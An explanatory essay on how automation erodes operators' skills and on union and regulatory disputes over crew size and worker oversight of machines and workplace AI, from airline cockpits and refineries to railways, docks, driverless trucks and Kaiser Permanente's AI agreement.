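If a machine fails on average once every 2,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year sees a failure about every 13 months. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, he sees one about every 11 years. Assuming failures happen at random, a new operator on the improved machine has a 64% chance of working for five years without seeing one, compared with about 1% on the old machine.

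A union that wins this operator a job for life, but no practice, secures little more than his presence. The guarantee may seem to work at first, because the people it protects learned the work by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Staffing figures would not show the loss, as with the firemen on diesel locomotives. If the contract also gave each operator four simulated failures a year, he would deal with about 44 between one real failure and the next.

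The more reliable machine may be safer even if its operator loses the skill to take over. If operators corrected nine out of ten failures on the old machine, one failure went uncorrected every 20,000 hours. The new machine fails only once every 20,000 hours, so it is no worse even if its operator can't correct any failures. Losing the skill matters most when the remaining failures are harder to understand or do more harm than the ones engineers eliminated. This is a real danger because engineers are best at eliminating the faults they can foresee.

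Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during every shift or, where this was impossible, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

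These remedies can also backfire. Bainbridge argued that automation can worsen the problem it is meant to solve, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her argument to training, procedures and design in *The ironies of 'human factors'*.

### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge built her argument from other people's research and did not test it herself. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested part of it on 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator, they flew with the autopilot and by hand. For some of the hand flying they had a flight director, a display that shows them how to move the controls, and for the rest they had only the basic instruments.

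Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, yet most of the group's hand flying was sound. While approaching the airport area without these aids, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. All of them had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them. All but one could tune the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. Most of the serious mistakes came when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon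 the landing. Three went below the minimum height for the approach. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot finished without an error of this kind.

Casner and colleagues also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. The pilots found it much easier to notice the fault than to work out what to do about it. All 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 followed the false reading away from their assigned altitude.

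About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thoughts they were having. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in attention accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. In a companion study from the same simulator sessions, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots' minds sometimes wandered in quiet periods, although designers had meant automation to give them more time to plan ahead.

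The study had no record of how well these pilots had once navigated and no comparison group that had always flown without automation, so it can't measure how much skill they had lost. Its results fit a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots and then stopped them flying for four months. Their manual flying skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight did not. The study included only 16 pilots, so the link between wandering thoughts and errors is suggestive at best, and weak navigators may have been less interested in the flight. The copilot in the simulator was told not to offer help, whereas a real colleague would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

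Bainbridge expected both manual and thinking skills to fade. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that thinking skills fade first, so requiring pilots to fly by hand occasionally may exercise the skill that needs practice least. Hand-flying skills can fade too, though. According to another Flight Safety Foundation article, pilots in one set of tests flew less well by hand than they and their airlines believed they could, and some airlines had added simulator sessions in response.

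### From the mill floor to the screen

Pilots stay inside the machine they are watching, but computers moved operators away from the machinery in the pulp mills that Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) came out of a five-year study of eight organisations, according to Publishers Weekly's *In Age of Smart Mach*. Mill operators had learned to judge the process with their bodies, and one operator could tell how wet a roll of pulp was by slapping it. After the mills computerised, operators sat in control rooms and read numbers from screens.

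Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects many of Zuboff's descriptions of the change. Operators felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and at first they distrusted the data. One said that learning to trust the computer meant knowing what each number stood for. Zuboff called the ability to reason about a process from symbols "intellective skill". Developing it began with connecting the numbers to real things, and workers who had stood beside the equipment had an advantage.

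Zuboff was more hopeful than Bainbridge. She saw that a computer which controls a process also records it, and thought operators could use this record to understand the plant better than they had on the floor. That would make up for some of the touch and smell they had lost as ways to oversee it. But they needed time to learn, access to the data and permission to act on it, and many managers were reluctant to grant these. One worker told Zuboff that management was afraid to let operators learn too much about the system. Another complained that managers were taking over operators' work on the system because the managers needed something to show for themselves.

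Some operators resisted without striking. They argued that their pay should rise with their new responsibilities, and when it didn't, they stopped doing some of the work or ignored what was on their screens. Managers who already doubted the operators then had another reason to limit their authority, which gave the operators less reason to pay attention.

Zuboff relied on interviews and observation, and did not count how many faults operators caught before and after the move. Burton-Jones found that later information systems researchers had used her theory only in a limited and piecemeal way. Zuboff's work is good evidence of how a control room can cut people off from a process, but not of how often it does so or how much damage results.

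### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots had to take over. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it up. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

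The copilots were present, had full authority over the aircraft and had time to act, since a crew that recognises a stall early can usually recover by lowering the nose. But according to the French accident investigators, neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the danger.

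Casner and colleagues' results weaken the explanation that the two pilots were unusually poor. In one of their tests, every airspeed display was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until they set off the stall warning. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France pilot should have done, but only five added thrust. Half the group set off the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the failures, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

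In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of flight AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court found that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with risks they knew about, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training. Air France knew about the problem with the probes but was waiting for Airbus's recommendations before replacing them, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. It is unclear whether a pilots' union had objected to the training before the crash.

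### One operator for three units at Texas City

The union at BP's Texas City refinery had complained about staffing more than four years before an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit that processes petrol ingredients. For three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower without letting any out at the bottom. The tower overflowed, and a cloud of vapour caught fire and exploded.

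The board operator, who ran the unit from a control room about 500 feet away, had very poor information. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the level gauge showed the liquid at about 8 feet and falling when it was actually at 158 feet. A separate alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on different screens, so the operator could easily miss that they didn't match.

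He was also doing what had once been two board operators' jobs. BP merged them in 1999, when it cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25%, and later added a third unit to the combined job. BP estimated that running all three units in normal conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. That left an hour and a half for a start-up, which needs far more attention than steady running. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second board operator during start-ups, but BP provided one only for certain stages. The supervisor who had experience of the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with similar knowledge replaced him. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night.

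In November 2000 the union complained to BP in writing that units were running with fewer operators than they needed for a safe emergency shutdown, and that overtime was tiring people out. BP did not resolve the complaint. A supervisor warned managers again in November 2004 that the three units needed two board operators. The union's contract did not help with fatigue, because it set minimum weekly hours but no maximum.

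It is hard to know whether a second board operator would have prevented the explosion. He would have seen the same false level, but he might have had time to compare the flows into and out of the tower and realise that it was filling. The Chemical Safety Board gave many other causes, including poor communication between shifts and the lack of an automatic device to shut off the flow, which could have worked however tired or busy the operators were.

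Additional staff would also have needed better training. The board operator had taken a general two-day course in troubleshooting and had no simulator to train on. BP expected operators to spend five hours a year reviewing start-ups and shutdowns. Between 1998 and 2004 the company halved its local training budget and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. After the explosion, the head of the department wrote that the accident would cost enough to equip every unit in the refinery with several simulators.

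The operator at Texas City had too much to do, unlike the bored monitor Bainbridge described. Alarms can also overload people. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, describes a 2022 refinery fire in Toledo, Ohio. In the 12 hours before the fire, the board operators received more than 3,700 alarms, and as many as 281 in one ten-minute period, when a person can respond to about ten.

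### When supervisors ran the refineries

Oil companies had long known they could run a refinery for a while without its usual operators. When workers at Shell's refinery near Houston struck in 1962, supervisors and engineers kept it going for almost a year. In February 2015 the United Steelworkers began a national refinery strike, partly over fatigue and staffing. At its height, about 7,000 workers were out at 15 plants, including refineries with roughly a fifth of American capacity. The strike included the Texas City refinery, which BP had sold to Marathon. Most of the refineries kept running with managers and other replacements. The national settlement that March provided for reviews of staffing and workload in which the union's safety representatives would take part.

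These strikes showed that an automated refinery depends much less on its operators from day to day than a machine shop does. At General Electric's shop in Lynn, supervisors had run the lathes badly during a strike. But the refinery strikes did not show that operators were unnecessary, because many supervisors had once been operators and had the same knowledge, and managers could often put off maintenance and risky start-ups until the strike was over.

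People also learn little about rare failures from a few quiet months. If the more reliable machine in the earlier example ran day and night through a 90-day strike, it would have only about a 10% chance of failing. Replacements who couldn't have handled a failure would therefore usually get through the strike without anyone finding out.

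## Disputes over crew size on trains, aircraft and docks, 2013–2026

Recent disputes over automation in transport have mostly been about how many people must staff a vehicle or machine. A number is easy to write into a law or contract, and an inspector can check it by counting. It is much harder to write a rule that keeps those people able to take over from the automation.

### One engineer at Lac-Mégantic

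On 5 July 2013 a locomotive engineer working alone brought 72 tank cars of crude oil to Nantes, Quebec, and parked them on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. His employer, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway, had introduced one-person trains on this route the year before. He set seven hand brakes and tested whether they would hold the train, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so he could not tell from it that the hand brakes were too weak. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, he also told a traffic controller that the lead locomotive was smoking heavily, and they agreed to deal with it in the morning. The taxi driver who collected him asked whether he should leave the locomotive in that state.

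The locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions, but its engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The railway failed to reach anyone with locomotive experience and sent a track foreman, who had none. As the air leaked away, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

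The investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. Their tests showed that one person could set enough brakes in a reasonable time, although the railway's two-person crews met its minimum number of hand brakes more consistently. The minimum for this train was nine, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed to hold it at between 17 and 26. If a conductor had been concerned about the smoke, his doubts would have carried more weight than a taxi driver's. But he would presumably have left for the hotel too, so nobody who understood the brakes would have been beside the train at midnight.

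The railway had planned about four hours of training for engineers before they worked alone. But it often gave them a shortened version in the last hour before their first solo trip, which did not cover how to secure a parked train. Nobody had ever tested this engineer on the procedure he got wrong. Canada soon banned one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods, which put a second person on board but did not by itself correct the training.

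### The American two-person rule

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, ordered a review of crew sizes a month after the accident. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2021, and the FRA started work on the rule again.

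The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule in April 2024 that requires two crew members on most trains. Smaller railroads can keep long-standing one-person operations, and can start new ones without approval if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's permission and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Railroads and their trade associations sued, but two of the three Eleventh Circuit judges upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

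Congress may write a two-person crew minimum into statute, which would be harder to remove than the FRA's rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026), a House committee voted 54–11 in May to add a rail safety measure with this requirement to a large transport bill, which still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, railroads and other businesses say the measure will cost them billions.

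Some of the FRA's evidence for the rule was weak. The agency pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Most trains already had two people on board during those years, so smaller crews can hardly explain the increase. The dissenting judge also objected that the agency had not linked these accidents to crew size.

The FRA's better argument was that automation does not do everything a conductor does. Positive Train Control, a system that American railroads had only recently finished installing, stops trains automatically to prevent certain collisions and derailments. The agency listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. Witnesses also described close calls. One former engineer had sounded his horn and bell at a young child on the track without effect, so his conductor ran out onto the nose of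 the locomotive to warn the child. These accounts are examples of how a second crew member can help, but they don't measure how often one is needed.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data support a minimum of two. Such data would take a long time to collect. If two-person trains would have two serious accidents a year over the distance that one-person trains run, and one-person trains were 50% more dangerous, a regulator would need about 18 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. The FRA's accident form also recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the cab, although the National Transportation Safety Board had asked the FRA in 2016 to collect that information.

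The Eleventh Circuit held that the FRA did not have to wait for accidents before acting. In 1963, arbitrators with equally thin evidence on safety had decided the other way and let the railroads remove most firemen. Railroads that get special approval for one-person trains must now send the FRA safety data every year, so the rule may eventually produce some of the evidence both sides lacked.

The rule keeps a second person on the crew, who also gives the engineer more time by sharing the work. Separate regulations require conductors to be qualified, but the crew-size rule does not require them to practise for emergencies. The judges read the rule as not requiring both people to be in the cab. A conductor elsewhere on the train can set a hand brake but can't see that the engineer has misread a signal.

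### Britain's trains without guards

In Britain the dispute was over who should close the train doors. In 2016 the company that ran Southern, a commuter network south of London, decided that drivers would close them on most of its trains, using pictures from cameras along the platform side. Its guards would become on-board supervisors, who looked after passengers but no longer decided when the train could leave. The guards' union, the RMT, began a long series of strikes that April, and the drivers' union, ASLEF, also took industrial action.

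Drivers had closed the doors on some other British routes since the 1980s. In January 2017 the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, concluded that Southern's method was safe if the company had suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. It also recommended improvements, such as better camera pictures.

A guard on the platform did not guarantee a safe departure either. At James Street station in Liverpool in 2011, a guard gave the signal to start while a teenage girl was leaning against the train. She fell beneath it and died, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. The guard had the view, training and authority that the union was defending, although one accident does not show which method is safer in general.

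The regulator's finding was mainly about getting trains safely out of stations. It did not settle how much a second trained person helps after a crash or a fire, especially if the driver is hurt, a point the unions stressed. In November 2017, ASLEF's members at Southern accepted a deal that kept a second person with safety training on the train except in specified circumstances. That person no longer had authority over departures or regular practice in managing them.

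### Washington goes back to automatic driving

Washington's Metro is a rare case of a railway going back from automatic to manual driving. Its trains ran automatically from the 1970s, with an operator in the cab, until June 2009, when one hit a stopped train and nine people were killed. The track equipment had failed to detect the stopped train, and the operator of the moving train braked too late. *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (Trains, 2024) notes that investigators eventually cleared the automatic driving system. Metro nevertheless had operators drive by hand while it dealt with other safety problems, and restored automatic driving only in December 2024, starting with the Red Line.

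Metro's staff told their board in 2023 that training had delayed the return to automatic train operation more than the equipment had. DCist's *Metrorail Safety Commission Says Automatic Train Operation Not Ready* also reports that some operators were using the automatic mode without permission. Some of Washington's operators evidently preferred the automatic system, unlike the plant operators Bainbridge described, who switched to manual control at night.

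After Washington's Metro resumed automatic driving, many trains stopped too far along the platform. In early 2025 the independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission counted 217 of these station overruns and refused to let Metro extend the system to other lines, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. Officials thought the old stopping equipment might be partly to blame. But Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* adds that some operators had caused overruns by pressing a button that overrides the automatic stop, so a high count of overrides there would have been a sign of poor oversight.

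Station overruns are usually less dangerous than running past a red signal, which can lead to a collision. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), presented to its board in April, reports that no Red Line train had passed a red signal since automatic driving returned. Four months is a short time to judge a rare event. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) covers 42 cases since 2021 and finds that automatic driving could have prevented only six. Of the rest, 23 happened away from the main lines and 13 involved kinds of movement for which it would have given no protection. The causes of the 42 overruns included inadequate training, poor communication and lost concentration.

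Operators will still have to make many of those movements by hand, but they will get less daily practice. The loss of skill may be small at first, because everyone who was driving in 2024 had driven by hand.

Metro extended automatic driving to all its lines by June 2025, while still working on the overruns. Operators on the automatic lines had to complete a course and wear a sticker on their badge to prove it, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025). The sticker does not show how recently an operator has dealt with a failure. That August, the commission's *Safety Audit of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2025) found that Metro gave its train operators no refresher training on incidents and emergencies.

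The operators' union, ATU Local 689, had asked Metro to reduce the overruns before automating further. In *Union Critical of WMATA Plan to Ignore State of Good Repair*, the union also insists on keeping human operators in the cab. Metro has kept them there, with the authority to stop the train. Their lack of refresher training matters more now than when they drove every train themselves.

### One pilot awake in cruise

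On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, airlines could make some long flights with only two pilots, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other rested. A more radical proposal, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the whole flight.

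The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying both ideas in 2021. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Its research project assessed the risks of each proposal (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*) and examined how airlines would have to train pilots in teamwork, automation and emergency procedures. EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new cockpit technology before it goes any further.

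This conclusion does not prove that a lone pilot would be more dangerous. The 1981 Task Force also had no clear evidence of a difference in safety between crew sizes, and it endorsed the smaller crew. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, as the FRA did with the largest railroads.

Pilots' organisations have campaigned against both proposals. The pilots' federation IFALPA warned in a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, that a lone pilot could become overloaded, tired or incapacitated, and could let small problems grow into errors. It argued that automation can help two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. After EASA published its report, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, told FLYER that the idea had stalled for now.

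The risk the pilots describe is real, though they also have jobs to protect. Two pilots were at the controls of Air France 447 and failed to recover in the few minutes they had, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. But a pilot alone would have had to fly, work out what was wrong and summon a colleague, who would then have needed time to wake up and understand the situation.

The two-pilot requirement keeps two people in the cockpit and protects the time they have to oversee the aircraft. Aviation also has separate rules requiring practice, which the other industries in these disputes largely lack. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days and must pass regular simulator checks. Those landings give little practice at diagnosing a rare fault in the cruise, so the simulator sessions have to provide it.

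### A worker for every crane

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The union and employers agreed on wages but still disagreed about technology. A source told the Journal of Commerce (2024) that the dispute was about rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. Longshore workers operate these cranes from an office, whereas most other equipment needs a person on the machine.

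The dockworkers' union had said it would not accept even partial automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. But its members voted by nearly 99% for a contract that allows some, Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reports. The contract also raises pay by 62% over six years. If the union and employers cannot agree on a new technology, the dispute goes to arbitration. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says that the contract keeps out fully automated terminals like one in Long Beach, California, but that partial automation will probably continue to threaten jobs.

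FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* sets out the contract's main terms. Employers must have at least one ILA worker for each gantry crane. The worker may operate it remotely if he oversees the complete handling process. The union can audit new technology once it is in use, and an employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day. Employers also may not use automation or AI for clerical work.

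The crane rule protects workers' time better than the train rules do, because it limits how many machines one person has to watch. If each crane moves 20 containers an hour, a worker watching one crane has three minutes per container, while a worker watching five would have 36 seconds. New York's typographers won a similar limit in 1961.

A worker who oversees every move has a better idea of what the crane is doing than one who is alerted only when something jams. Overseeing also gives the worker some practice, but watching a crane set down a container is easier than operating it in a high wind. If the machine does most of the lifting, workers could lose that skill even under a contract that keeps one worker for every crane.

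### A person in the driverless truck

The Teamsters, the American truck drivers' union, have tried to get a similar guarantee from California's legislature. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill that would have banned self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds from public roads unless a human driver was on board, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fortune's *Bill requiring human drivers for self-driving trucks vetoed* (2023) quotes the head of the state's labour federation, who estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs. The legislature passed another bill the next year, requiring a human safety operator in the vehicle, and Newsom vetoed that too, as CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) records.

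A third, narrower bill, AB 33, would require a trained operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods directly to homes or businesses, according to the Teamsters (2025). The state would collect data, and the legislature would review safety before allowing deliveries without human oversight. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the Senate, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *California Assembly Passes AB 33* (2025).

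California's Department of Motor Vehicles began allowing tests of autonomous heavy trucks in April 2026, and in August Kodiak became the first company to get a permit, according to Herger (2026), in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that companies can now apply both to test driverless heavy trucks and to put them into service. The Teamsters sued over the new rules on 5 August. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the lawsuit obstruction by a union that used to adapt to new technology.

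In a press release supporting AB 33, the Teamsters (2025) cited Aurora, which had put people back in its driverless trucks after less than three weeks without them. Aurora said that the trucks' manufacturer had asked for someone in the driver's seat, and that this person would observe and not drive. If so, the case is weak evidence that the trucks needed a driver. It also shows that requiring a person on board may achieve little if the rule doesn't say what that person has to do.

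The 2024 bill was more specific. The California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes the bill's author as saying that a certified operator would supervise the vehicle and respond to unexpected driving. That would keep a person in the truck with the authority to intervene, and a certificate is some evidence of skill. But an operator who spends whole shifts watching a truck drive itself gets almost no practice at driving it. At 65 miles an hour the truck covers about 95 feet every second, so an operator who had to take over would have very little time to recall those skills.

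## Bargaining over AI at work, 2023–2026

California's legislature could try to require a person in the cab of every driverless truck, but hospitals and offices have no single post from which someone could oversee the machines. A nurse or a clerk may use several AI tools in an hour alongside other work, so an inspector who counted the staff present would learn little about whether anyone checks the tools' output. Unions in these workplaces have instead bargained over notice of new tools, job security, training and who makes the final decision.

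### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

The broadest American agreement on AI at work covers about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff at Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics. Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions settled its terms in August 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe the talks, which they attended as observers. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, when they were trying to end a run of strikes. The two sides assigned the AI negotiations to a subgroup with 17 representatives from each side, which met six times between May and August for two or three days at a time.

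Managers still decide which AI tools Kaiser buys or builds. The agreement sets up a national task force of five union and five management members. The task force receives information about projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions and makes recommendations, but has no veto. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which front-line workers and managers, often with doctors, meet to improve their department. These teams will now look for problems that AI might solve. The negotiators did not settle how the teams would pass ideas to the task force.

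The two sides argued most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted workers involved from "inception", when somebody first defines the problem and compares possible solutions. Managers sometimes said the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning. They were concerned about speed and confidentiality, and one pointed out that pilot projects begin all over the company, so a promise to involve workers at inception could produce endless grievances. Under the final text, *AI and Technology* (2025) by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, workers' input "may include" every stage from identifying the problem to evaluating the result, so Kaiser has not promised input at any particular stage. Norway's data agreements of the 1970s gave workers a firmer right to information before an employer introduced a system.

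The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser was already using. Managers replied that this might not be feasible because regions and departments buy their own software. Without a list, a worker may not know that a recommendation came from AI and needs checking.

The agreement promises little specific training. The task force can say what workers need to learn, but other departments write the courses. The unit-based teams get training in innovation, and an existing fund still pays for career development, although some negotiators thought it too slow for people whose jobs were about to change. The text does not require Kaiser to teach workers how a tool tends to fail or to let them practise without it. Kochan and colleagues suggest training some union members to advise their colleagues, an approach that worked when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. They also suggest screens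 that prompt workers to describe their own thinking, so they rely less on the AI and keep their skills.

### When a clinician disagrees with the AI

The negotiators disagreed over the word "override". Managers said that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make the decisions and holds them responsible, so clinicians didn't need a new right to overrule a machine. The unions asked about unlicensed members who know their work well enough to see that a recommendation is wrong. The compromise was that AI should complement clinical judgement and professional practice "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The negotiators included "professional practice" to cover staff who are not clinicians.

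Suppose an AI tool ranks a caller as a routine case, but the clerk on the line hears that she is short of breath. The clerk can cite the ability to intervene and move the caller up the queue. If a supervisor later decides that this was not appropriate, the AI agreement has no test for deciding who was right and no protection for the clerk. Kochan and colleagues conclude that this part of the agreement states shared values but sets no clear, enforceable limits. They note that the local contracts may cover such protections more fully.

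Job security is the strongest part of the arrangement and long predates the AI agreement. Early in the partnership, the unions won protection against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. In March 2026, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2026) signed a memorandum that keeps that protection and the training fund in force. This should keep experienced workers in their jobs long enough to recognise the new tools' mistakes, at least as long as they still do enough of the work themselves to know what a good result looks like.

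The AI agreement was nearly lost in a dispute over pay. The unions struck for five days in October 2025. In January 2026 about 31,000 nurses and other specialists walked out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). They stayed out for four weeks. Kaiser stopped negotiating nationally and dealt with each local union instead. By mid-April union members had ratified 52 contracts, as Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports, and each included the AI agreement as an addendum.

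It is too early to judge the results. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, by about the middle of August 2026. In July, Kochan and colleagues were still listing what the two sides needed to do. By late September, Kaiser was upgrading the database that tracks its teams' projects, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. Neither account gives figures for how often staff correct an AI tool or how many of its errors they miss. Kochan had presented his own ideas on worker involvement to both sides before the talks, and both sides reviewed a draft of the report, so its praise for the agreement needs some caution, although it does discuss the weak wording openly.

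### Nurses who are not covered

Nurses in Kaiser's California call centres belong to a different union, the California Nurses Association, which is not part of the agreement. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call time for weeks. Kaiser replied that it does not use average call times to assess performance and that people review what its tools produce.

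Seven nurses are too few to show how common this is, and their union was about to negotiate a new contract. But if they are right, the pressure would affect how well they oversee any AI tool that advises them. A nurse who doubts a recommendation needs a few more minutes to ask questions, and those minutes would count against her. Kaiser nurses held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and the association began bargaining for 25,000 of them in July.

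Some nurses have won a say in AI before their hospitals start using it. In 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit chain, ratified contracts that give them a voice in how the company introduces AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. Pat Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital can review AI before the hospital uses it, a first for a nurses' contract in the state. The association also included AI in its bargaining platform for New York City, where about 15,000 nurses went on strike in January 2026.

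These clauses apply before a hospital starts using a tool, but nurses also need authority once it is in use. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024, and Healthcare Brew reports that 29% said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement. Almost half said that automated reports often didn't match their own assessments. The union is campaigning on the subject, so its survey may have attracted the most dissatisfied members, and nobody checked whether the nurses or the reports were right. Even so, the answers cast doubt on the assumption by Kaiser's managers that a licence guarantees the power to overrule a machine.

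### Writers, journalists and car workers

Hollywood's screenwriters and actors made AI a central issue in two long strikes in 2023. Under the writers' agreement, a writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require it. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them.

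The two agreements affect oversight differently. Writers who still draft scripts keep the skill needed to judge a machine's draft, and the disclosure rule means they know which drafts to be suspicious of. The consent rule protects actors' control over their faces and voices, but it doesn't require anyone to look for mistakes.

The union contract for journalists at the political news site Politico required 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect their work, and human oversight of AI used in gathering news. Politico published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and later sold subscribers a tool that generated reports from its journalism. Late in 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract. Readers had already seen the AI's output by then, so the clause served as a penalty and a warning but did not prevent the errors in that output.

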